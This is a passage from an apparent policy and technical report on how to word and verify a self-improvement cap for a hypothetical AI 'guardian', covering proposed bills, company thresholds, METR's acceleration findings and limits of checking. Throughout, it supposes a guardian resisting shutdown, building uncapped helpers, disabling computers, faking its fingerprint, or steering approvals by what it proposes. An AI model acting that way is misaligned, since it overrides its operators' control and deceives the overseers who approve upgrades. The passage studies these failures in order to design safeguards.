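Under a world cap, the rule becomes "No AI system may exceed the cap." This wording removes the indexical gap because it doesn't refer to "you". A helper that exceeds the cap breaks the rule whether the guardian builds it, pays for it, argues for it or merely lets it exist, so nobody has to define "create". A red line that scientists have proposed, discussed below, also extends to new systems.

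A world cap also suits a guardian, whose task is already to find and stop dangerous AI projects. It prohibits both a rival's system and the guardian's own helper, whereas an indexical cap, which limits only the guardian itself, would let the guardian treat the rival's system as a threat and its helper as an asset.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to make sure the rule holds. If the guardian is responsible for that, the prohibition becomes a goal about the whole world. A guardian can obey "Do not build a system above the cap" by doing nothing, but doing nothing won't ensure that no such system exists.

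Suppose 1,000 university groups each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of producing a system above the cap. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The guardian could reduce this almost to zero by disabling every large computer on Earth, and the goal gives it no reason not to. The goal also gives it a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't stop anyone once it is off. Goertzel's plan to hand the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years would also violate the prohibition.

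A world cap can reintroduce the problem of the uncapped helper. Suppose the guardian expects five rival systems to exceed the cap over the next decade, and one uncapped helper would prevent four of them. Building the helper would reduce the number of violations from five to two (the helper and the remaining rival), so a guardian that minimises violations would build it.

Drafters can keep the useful part of the world cap by specifying separately who must refrain from acting and whose capability counts, which the word "you" had combined. The rule should restrict the guardian's actions but count the capability of every AI system: "The guardian may not contribute to any AI system above the cap." A guardian that does nothing complies, and the rule gives it no reason to disable computers. It may not build the helper even to prevent four other violations. This gives up real protection if the rivals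 are dangerous, but a guardian that could make such exceptions would decide for itself when the cap applied.

The guardian still has the separate task of stopping rivals, and the operators can limit the methods it uses. Without such limits, that task could justify disabling the computers, however the cap is worded.

### How an inherited cap can loosen

A helper below the cap might build something above it, so the same prohibition must cover the guardian's helpers and any helpers they create. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the general difficulty as the *tiling agents problem*, in which an agent tries to ensure it can trust its future selves. When an inheritance clause passes the prohibition from one agent to the next, small differences in interpretation can accumulate even if every agent tries to comply.

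Suppose the original ceiling for planning is 40. Each helper allows the next one a ceiling 5 per cent higher than its own, because it treats such a small difference as measurement error.

| Generation | Ceiling in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 51 |
| 10 | 65 |
| 15 | 83 |

The ceiling more than doubles after 15 generations, though no step looks unreasonable. If a generation takes a week, the doubling takes less than four months.

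The average ceiling can understate the loosening. Suppose instead that each helper makes two more, one with the same ceiling as its own and one with a ceiling 5 per cent higher. In the tenth generation there are 1,024 helpers with an average ceiling of about 51, but one of them has a ceiling of 65. That helper is the most dangerous and also likely the most useful, so a guardian choosing among them for performance would tend to pick it.

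Checking each generation does not necessarily prevent this. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a series of programs that pass every check while getting worse. With ten tasks, it works like this:

1. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for a checker with a time limit. The checker gives it 0.
2. Each update makes the program fast at one more task and unable to do another. The checker sees only the gain and accepts the update.
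3. After five updates, the checker's score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks that the program can really solve has fallen from 10 to 5.

If the tasks were situations in which a helper should respect its cap, each generation would appear more obedient than the last while actually being less obedient, even though no program in the series is trying to deceive the checker. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the check with more time, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast such losses can grow if the system proposing the updates adapts to the schedule of these longer checks.

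Research on agents that reason by formal proof found a related effect. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises a result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff about agents that build a successor only after proving that doing so will satisfy a set condition. In their setting, each agent in the series must use a weaker logical theory than the one before. This *Löbian obstacle* arises because a consistent theory of the relevant kind can't prove its own reliability, so an agent can't fully verify the reasoning of a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The rule itself doesn't weaken, but later agents can prove less and so can justify less.

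This weakening need not happen. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a level of deductive power set at the start. Neither result applies directly to language models, which don't act on formal proofs.

Exact copying of the rule helps, but it may not be enough. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, every spawned agent inherits its safety values word for word. The agent may have learned those values imperfectly, and the proven limit on its probability of failure contains a factor that grows with the number of rounds T:

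(γ^(−T) − 1) ÷ (γ^(−1) − 1)

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about 17 after ten rounds of activity (not generations) and about 1,700 after 50. The guarantee therefore loosens over time even if the wording of the prohibition stays the same, though this doesn't mean that failures become more common.

Two measures would remove most of the risk for a guardian. The makers can test every helper against the original reference copy instead of its immediate parent, so that 5 per cent can't compound. They can also forbid helpers to create anything, which limits the series to one generation. The guardian then has to start all its helpers itself. This is less convenient when a helper turns out to need another halfway through a task, but it leaves the operators with far fewer systems to track.

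### The clause amended for creations

The amended clause keeps the existing rules on learning, tools, listed outside services and computing power. It covers any program that the makers' tests can be run on, so nobody has to decide whether the program is an agent.

> No part of the guardian may raise the guardian's capability more than the permitted margin above that of its reference copy. Nor may it contribute to any other AI system that would exceed the same limit on any listed skill, whoever makes or controls that system. An AI system is any program that can take the makers' tests. Contributing means building, training, starting or paying for the system, or supplying a part, method, data or argument that helps bring it about, if a competent forecaster with the guardian's information would have expected this. Related acts count together. Reports to the operators are not contributions. The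 guardian may start helpers for a named case. They count as part of the guardian in every test and share its computing allowance, and the guardian must delete them when it closes the case. No helper may start or contribute to another AI system. The guardian must report every AI project it finds to the operators within a day, and only the operators may decide to leave one alone. This clause does not authorise the guardian to stop anyone else from exceeding the limit, which it may do only as part of its separate task and by methods the operators have approved.

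## How red lines, company policies and bills word the prohibition

The clause as written so far restricts the guardian itself, while most of the wordings that scientists, companies and legislators have proposed restrict what people may build or run. If a guardian retrained itself against its operators' wishes, it would break the clause, but a court applying a law for developers might find nobody to convict. These proposals are still the most concrete wordings available, because their drafters had to decide how to treat new systems, human approval and borderline cases.

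### The 2024 red line

In March 2024, scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed on a short list of red lines, or limits that governments should enforce on every AI system. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

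A red line that forbids the ability to self-improve is stricter than a ban on doing it. A coding agent that can edit its own scaffold crosses the line even if it never does so, unless its developers have locked the files and the agent needs a person's help to open them. The developers would have to show that the ability is absent, for example through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

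Including new systems closes much of the subagent loophole. A guardian couldn't build a slightly weaker helper and let it improve itself, because the helper would be under the same rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to narrow helpers. A program might break ciphers far better than the guardian and do nothing else, so "similar or greater" ability needs a separate comparison for each skill.

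The exemption for human approval is the weakest part, because it doesn't specify whose approval counts. A guardian that pays a contractor to build a stronger system has a human's explicit approval and plenty of human assistance. Because the exemption requires assistance as well as approval, a signature isn't enough, but an employee who presses the button to start a training run has arguably assisted. The red line also doesn't define "improve", so a guardian might need permission for every useful note it saved.

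### Bans on a level of power

The campaign group ControlAI, whose earlier plan *A Narrow Path* sought to stop AI systems from improving other AI systems, has also drafted a complete statute for the United Kingdom. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system by its possible effects, as any AI system that can seriously damage national security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating such a system would carry a sentence of up to life imprisonment.

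In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a similar ban. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary doesn't mention self-improvement.

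Under definitions like these, a system above the line is illegal however it got there, whether by retraining, renting computers or using a helper. The American phrase about easy modification also covers abilities that a system has but hasn't shown, which matters because a different harness can add 36 points to a model's score.

The same definitions would prohibit the guardian. To shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere, it must be able to overcome whoever protects them, including a government, so it would probably meet ControlAI's definition as soon as it was running. The British state couldn't run it either, because the ban binds the Crown. Goertzel's nanny, whose intelligence is somewhat above the human level, would meet the first American definition. A country that wanted a guardian would have to write an exception for it, and would then need separate wording to stop the exempted system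 from growing.

A ban on a level of power also permits any amount of growth below that level. Once a system has crossed ControlAI's line, enforcement may come too late, since the police are among the authorities it may be able to defeat. ControlAI therefore adds controls on three kinds of "precursor":

| Precursor | First examples | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who gets it, how much and, if they know, for what purpose |
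| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take prescribed precautions against any "material" improvement |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally pursue them |

The skills in the bill resemble the guardian's list of ceilings. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase. Regulations may add test thresholds, but only as evidence. Because the bill has no reference copy, a long series of improvements, each too small to seem meaningful, could add up to a large one. The record of computing power would show that a guardian had rented a thousand computers, but not that it had rewritten its software to get five times as much work from the computers it already had.

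### Bans on automated research

The third precursor comes closest to a prohibition on self-improvement. ControlAI defines automated AI research and development as the objective of enabling AI systems to do AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". Its examples include choosing research ideas, training and testing systems, generating training data, changing reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

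1. It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage".

The ban could apply widely. Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent rewrote its own scaffold for 15 rounds, choosing an improvement in each. Unless the researchers approved each choice beforehand, the agent probably had material autonomy, and the experiment, which cost about $7,000, could lead to a life sentence. Zweiger and colleagues' model, which wrote study notes for its own retraining, would probably fall outside the ban because the researchers had specified the method.

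This clause is purpose-based and applies to people, since the offence is intentionally pursuing the objective. If a guardian automated its own development without its operators' knowledge, the operators would not have had that objective, but they might still be guilty of recklessly developing superintelligence if they had ignored a substantial risk. The guardian couldn't commit either offence, because the bill applies to people, companies and other legal persons.

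Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would also restrict the process of self-improvement. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that independently change their main objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards are in place and a new agency has approved the activity. Stan had not seen the bill as of late September and relied on CNBC's account of a summary, so it is unclear how the bill treats new systems.

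The part about objectives and shutdown controls prohibits specific acts and is fairly easy to apply. The part about recursive improvement would still permit one very large gain, or a series of gains that each take more resources than the last. However, Khanna's exemption is stricter than the one in the 2024 red line because it specifies who must approve.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have federal evaluators monitor self-improvement but would not prohibit anything. According to the announcement from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the evaluators would track how far AI systems develop later models by themselves and test frontier models for this ability before release. They could also request developers' internal figures, including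 estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. These estimates would help an overseer and provide a way to measure "human involvement".

| Text | Who must obey | What it forbids | Does it cover new systems? | What it exempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | Developers, through governments | The ability to copy or improve itself | Yes, if "of similar or greater abilities" | Improvement with human approval and assistance |
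| ControlAI's UK bill | People, organisations and the Crown | Superintelligence, and AI research with material autonomy | Yes | Research that a person specifies or approves before each material stage |
| Khanna's bill, as Stan describes it | AI companies and their staff | Recursive self-improvement, and changes to a model's own objectives or controls | Unclear | Activity that a federal agency approves |
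| Sanders and Casar's bill | Any person or entity | Superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI development | Yes, above the line | Development under the new agency's rules, once the pause ends |
| Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes it | Federal evaluators | Nothing | It tracks them | Not applicable |

### Company thresholds

The largest AI companies use thresholds instead of prohibitions. They commit to stronger safeguards, but not necessarily to stopping, when a model or the company's research as a whole reaches a certain point.

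The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, relative to a 2024 baseline, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains this for several months. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also have two levels. One covers AI that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other covers AI that could fully automate any Google team working on AI improvement, at roughly the same cost.

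Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
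2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development, by the time it reaches this point.

Anthropic's threshold and parts of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's concern the speed of a whole research programme, not the capability of one system. They are poor models for a cap because a guardian that improved at the historical rate would never reach a threshold for acceleration, however capable it became. The companies also chose different speeds, so a developer making progress at three times its old rate would be past Anthropic's twofold threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

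### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR, the nonprofit that produces the time-horizon estimates, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. The full report ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

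The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

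METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a speed of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7. The threshold in Anthropic's second condition therefore depends on whether AI must account for a full doubling or only most of one.

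The estimate also changes with the data and method:

| Estimate | Times the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's models compared with those of other companies | 1.4 |
| Philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the index | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own estimate in its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

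*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the second and third of these figures. METR suggests the figure from the comparison with other companies may be lower because Anthropic was catching up, or because its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The Haiku figure is lower than METR's main estimate because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

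Ord objects that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs often produce a single jump in ability. If analysts treat Mythos as a jump, the remaining trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before. As Rodriguez reports, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left visible. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

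That reply may be correct, but outsiders cannot test it. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

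More disclosure would not remove the index's limits. It measures tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Infobae adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change. If a law defined self-improvement as a doubling of speed, a company could dispute the baseline years, the models and the tests before anyone examined the cause.

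Assessments differ on whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR analysed the company's private numbers and got 1.97, which is below 2 but by a margin far too small for the data to support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

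Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, concluded from the redacted report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned in one filing that it might "imminently" cross the line. According to Rodriguez, the company stated in a later filing that it had crossed it, based on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models.

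Because the first condition says "expects", that conclusion didn't require proof of a measured doubling. A guardian's overseers should copy this part of the policy, since they would probably act late if they waited for a statistically certain breach. Even with 11 weeks of unusual access, experts couldn't clearly distinguish 1.4 from 2.

### Whose improvement is it?

Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions on its own. Two press accounts differ on whether such assistance counts as recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its successor without any human intervention, a standard Anthropic hasn't met. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* applies it when AI helps to train and improve later systems so effectively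 that it sharply accelerates progress. METR's finding describes a fairly clear case under this second definition.

Campaigners and researchers disagree along similar lines about what to ban. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would ban fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, a ban that would leave Anthropic's current methods legal. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, wants governments to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. The policy analyst Dean Ball separates weak from strong recursion and opposes a ban on the weak kind. Weak recursion presumably means that AI speeds up research that people direct, while strong recursion means that AI directs the research itself.

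A ban on weak recursion would be hard to keep narrow. It could cover a researcher who asks a coding assistant to fix a training program, or a chip engineer who uses AI to check a design. But a ban on only strong recursion would miss the acceleration that METR measured, and progress could become very fast while people were still involved in the process.

Cotra's rough model suggests how small the human share may already be. Training compute and better methods both contribute to progress, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires discovering them about two to three times as fast. Discovery takes research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(L × C), so tripling it takes nine times the labour if C grows as before. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates, very uncertainly,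 that ten times the labour is needed.

Anthropic employees reported a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and question framing. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, the same researchers would do about a tenth as much without AI, yet they still choose what to work on. The improvement would therefore count as mostly the AI's own if measured by labour, but as the researchers' if measured by decisions.

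Decisions seem the better basis, but only if people make them. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 changes a day to its own software, and one engineer has eight hours to review them, or 2.4 minutes each. If one change in a hundred is harmful and the engineer catches half of those, one harmful change gets through every day with explicit human approval. The system can also influence the outcome through what it proposes. If it develops five possible upgrades and presents only the one it ranks highest, the engineer's approval is genuine, but the system has made most of the choice by ruling out the other four.

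ControlAI's definition of material autonomy has this weakness, because a system must meet both conditions. A system that shaped the whole research agenda would still lack material autonomy if somebody approved each stage in advance. Replacing "and" with "or" would make the definition too broad, since any useful suggestion from an AI system could then count as material influence. Anthropic's filing points to a stricter standard. UA.News reports that the company doesn't expect to be able to let Claude design new generations of models safely without "meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process". To understand the process, an engineer would have to know why the new version performs better, whereas she could approve it knowing only that it passed its tests.

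A strict version of this would be a heavy burden on a laboratory, because AI assistance is now part of its ordinary work. A guardian's operators can follow it more easily, since the guardian's job is to stop dangerous projects and it doesn't need to do AI research on itself. They can keep the guardian out of the design of its own upgrades entirely. They would get upgrades more slowly and lose the best source of advice on the guardian's failures, though they could still learn from its case reports where it had failed and what had worked. If they used another AI system to design the upgrades, they would have to understand that system's work as well.

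The clause already reserves upgrades for the operators, but it doesn't yet prevent them from approving whatever the guardian designs. Three further rules would narrow the exemption:

> Only the operators can approve an upgrade, and they must approve each one separately. They must choose the upgrade's purpose, compare it with alternatives, and be able to explain what it changes and why it should work. The guardian may report what happened in its cases, including the techniques it used, but it may not design, recommend, select or test an upgrade to itself.

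## Whether anyone can check that the prohibition is kept

Before the operators approve an upgrade, they need to know exactly which system they are upgrading, and afterwards they need to know that nothing else has altered it. They can often check easily whether the guardian has changed, but checking whether a change made it more capable is much harder, and in the most general case no program can always determine this.

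### Fingerprints

Comparing fingerprints of a weight file reveals even one altered weight. A cryptographic hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight from 0.50 to 0.48 changes about half the bits. A 256-bit fingerprint has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody can expect to find a different file with the same fingerprint by trial and error.

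The operators have to calculate the fingerprint from the file that is running, on equipment the guardian doesn't control, because a guardian that reported its own fingerprint could repeat the old one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) takes a similar precaution in an experiment on repairing small programs. Its software uses hashes to identify files but checks a program's content again before accepting it.

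The operators can't tell from a fingerprint how large a change was or what effect it had. Correcting a date in a log file and retraining every weight both produce a new fingerprint unrelated to the old one. To learn whether the guardian became more capable, the operators have to find out what the changed program does.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that limits how well any program can check the behaviour of other programs. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checking program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

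The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this for every program and input. Suppose that somebody nevertheless built a perfect capability checker, which could always determine whether a program's planning score is at most C, with C set at 40. Anyone could then solve the halting problem as follows:

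1. Take any program A and any input for it.
2. Write a new program, B, that first runs A on that input and ignores the result. If A finishes, B goes on to act as a known planning program that scores 90.
3. Give B to the checker without running it.
4. If the checker finds that B exceeds the cap, A must finish, because B reaches the planning program only after A is done. If the checker finds that B is within the cap, A must run forever, because B then never produces a plan and scores 0.

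Since nobody can solve the halting problem for every program, the perfect checker can't exist.

Suppose, for example, that A searches the odd numbers for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as the even number 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have never found such an odd number or proved that none exists. To decide whether B is within the cap, the checker would have to settle that question.

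The theorem leaves many useful questions answerable, and small differences in wording matter:

| What an overseer wants to know about a helper program | Can a checker always find out? |
|---|---|
| Does its code contain a command that starts another program? | Yes, by reading the code |
| Will it ever start another program? | No |
| Does it score above 40 on these 500 tests, with an hour for each? | Yes, by running it |
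| Could it score above 40 if it had unlimited time? | No |

Moser and colleagues prove a related result about updates, using a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Their candidate update is an improvement exactly when the checker rejects it. Under a cap, such a program would act as the strong planner if the checker accepted it and do nothing if the checker rejected it, so the checker would be wrong either way.

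The theorems also rule out several ways around the result. A checker that only has to pick one real improvement from a list can fail in the same way, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. Letting the checker make random decisions doesn't help if it may be wrong at most a third of the time, because running it on every possible sequence of coin tosses and taking the more common verdict would give the perfect checker already ruled out. Keeping the checker secret makes it harder to write a program that the checker gets wrong, but such a program still exists. The theorems don't cover a checker that consults a person, so although people can make mistakes, the proof doesn't show that they must.

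### Harm by a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same kind of proof to harm instead of capability. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program to the end and then carries out an action that harms people. The paper assumes that running the other program is harmless in itself, because that program has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm then harms people only if the other program finishes, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

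One argument about superintelligence assumes that such a machine can run any program on any input. Its conclusion is that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let the machine act, and that nobody can always determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of theoretical machines with only five working states. One runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. When they wrote, researchers believed that about 40 others would run forever but had not proved it.

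The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests because Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm *and* letting it run otherwise. By this definition, an operator who leaves the machine switched off has not contained it. The proof rules out a strategy that never makes either mistake, but a guardian's overseers could accept many unnecessary refusals if that prevented a dangerous approval.

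### Chosen programs and finite machines

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle every possible program, but the operators decide which programs their checker must handle. They could require every helper to be written in a simple language in which each loop runs a fixed number of times, so that every program finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for a superintelligence because it would need a fully general language and would take the state of the world as input. That seems right for the guardian itself, but a helper that sorts customs records does not need a fully general language or that much input.

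Real computers are also finite, unlike the machines in Turing's proof. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reports an argument by Melo and others that a machine that has limited memory and is certain to stop can in principle be checked exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one fixed machine but notes that the check may take far too long. For example, if a helper bases its decision on 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^100 combinations to test, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years.

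Gumbau Mezquita adds that no procedure can confirm every safety rule that holds for all finite machines, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. This matters for a system that may rewrite itself into any other finite machine. A guardian that keeps to the clause can't do that, so its operators can check one machine at a time, which is easier.

Time limits make that task easier still. Moser and colleagues describe a checker that runs a fixed number of candidates for at most a fixed number of steps each. It always finishes, and it is always right about what the candidates achieve within the limit. The program that does the opposite of the checker's prediction can no longer defeat it, because that program would have to run the whole checker, which takes longer than the limit allows.

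The guarantee covers only the period tested. A helper that does nothing for an hour and then begins to plan will pass an hour-long test. The operators can prevent this later planning by stopping every helper after as many steps as its test covered. Each test must then be as long as the work, so a helper that needs a month of computing for a case also needs a month of computing for each test.

### A checker that refuses what it cannot approve

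A checker can avoid all wrong approvals if it may refuse any change it can't show to be acceptable. The simplest such checker refuses every change. A useful one approves some, and in a small example we can count the ones it refuses.

Lu's experiment uses programs that combine several yes-or-no inputs in pairs. Suppose a guardian has such a program that checks for eight signs of a hidden data centre, four in electricity records and four in shipping records. Four steps each combine two signs, two more steps combine those results, and a final step combines the last two results into the answer. Each of the seven steps can be AND, OR or XOR (exactly one of the two), so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible programs. At first every step is AND, so the program reports a site only if all eight signs are present.

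If the overseers can vouch for changes in the bottom row but not for changes higher up, their checker refuses any change that alters the upper three steps. It accepts 3^4 = 81 programs, including the original, so it permits 80 of the 2,186 possible changes. It refuses the other 2,106, or about 96 per cent, each of which would produce the right program for some task.

One refused change replaces the final AND with OR, so that the program would report a site if it showed all four electricity signs or all four shipping signs. This would help if smugglers had learned to hide their shipments. Lu proves that no choice of steps in the bottom row can produce the same results as this change.

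The share that the checker accepts falls quickly as the programs grow. The last row below applies the same rule to a program larger than any Lu tested.

| Signs | Possible programs | Programs accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 8 | 2,187 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14,348,907 | 6,561 | 0.05% |

With eight signs, the overseers could avoid these refusals by testing each program on all 256 combinations, but this becomes impractical as the number of signs grows.

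Limiting which programs a system may write doesn't limit how quickly it finds the right one. Lu compared two ways of searching the 2,187 programs. The first tried them in order and needed an average of 1,094 checks. The second used each failure to rule out other candidates and needed about 10 checks on average, and never more than 35. The first method would have succeeded within 35 checks only 1.6 per cent of the time. Both methods can reach the same programs, so an overseer who monitored only the permissions would miss this gain. The reduction in total computing power was smaller, because the second method still had to examine the candidates it skipped.

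A cautious checker for neural networks can do better than these percentages. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes one that approves a change to the weights only if it is smaller than m ÷ L, where m is the distance between the system's present behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and L is the most that behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the weights. Any change below this limit is safe. If m is 2 and L is 4, for example, the checker approves changes smaller than 0.5 and refuses all others, including harmless ones.

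Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with 147,456 adjustable numbers added to it. The checker approved 35.2 per cent of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, but the guarantee that it won't approve unsafe changes depends on an estimate of L. Without that estimate, Scrivens could give a guarantee only for up to 17,408 adjustable numbers. To use the method for a cap, a guardian's makers would also need to know how much a given change in the weights could raise a planning score.

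The alternative is a checker that judges whether a change *looks* safe, as a trained classifier does. Scrivens calculates how well the best possible classifier would do if the measured features of safe and unsafe changes followed two bell curves only one standard deviation apart, which is a heavy overlap. If the classifier were allowed at most one expected wrong approval over a million proposals, it would approve only about 87 in a million safe changes. With less overlap it would approve more.

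Another cautious design requires a formal proof with each change, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a checker must miss infinitely many real improvements. The same reasoning applies to a cap. An overseer can confirm that a program exceeds its cap by watching it do so, but a checker that requires proof must reject some programs that would never exceed the cap, because no proof of that is available.

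### Judging a system cleverer than the judge

These checkers treat a program as something to run or analyse. The operators may also have to judge a system that can think of plans that would never occur to them. If they could predict all its choices, they could make the same choices without it.

Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov, but they could examine how it searched through possible games and conclude that the search was competently aimed at winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that people can become less sure of such a program's next move while becoming more sure that it will win.

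Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* examines how an agent can reason reliably in this way about its own future versions, even if they are far more intelligent. The agent has to approve a design for general reasons, because it can't list everything the new version will see, think and do.

This kind of reasoning helps less with a cap than with chess. Deep Blue's programmers wanted to know that it would play *at least* well enough to win, and nobody needed to show that it couldn't play better. A cap requires assurance that a system can do *no more* than a certain amount. Knowing that a guardian competently pursues its goal doesn't establish an upper limit on what it might achieve, and neither do tests that may miss some of its abilities.

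The guardian is in a better position than its operators when it judges a helper. A helper within the cap is no more capable than the guardian, so the guardian may be able to follow the helper's work in detail. The guardian would lose that advantage with a stronger helper, the kind that most needs checking.

### The Löbian obstacle

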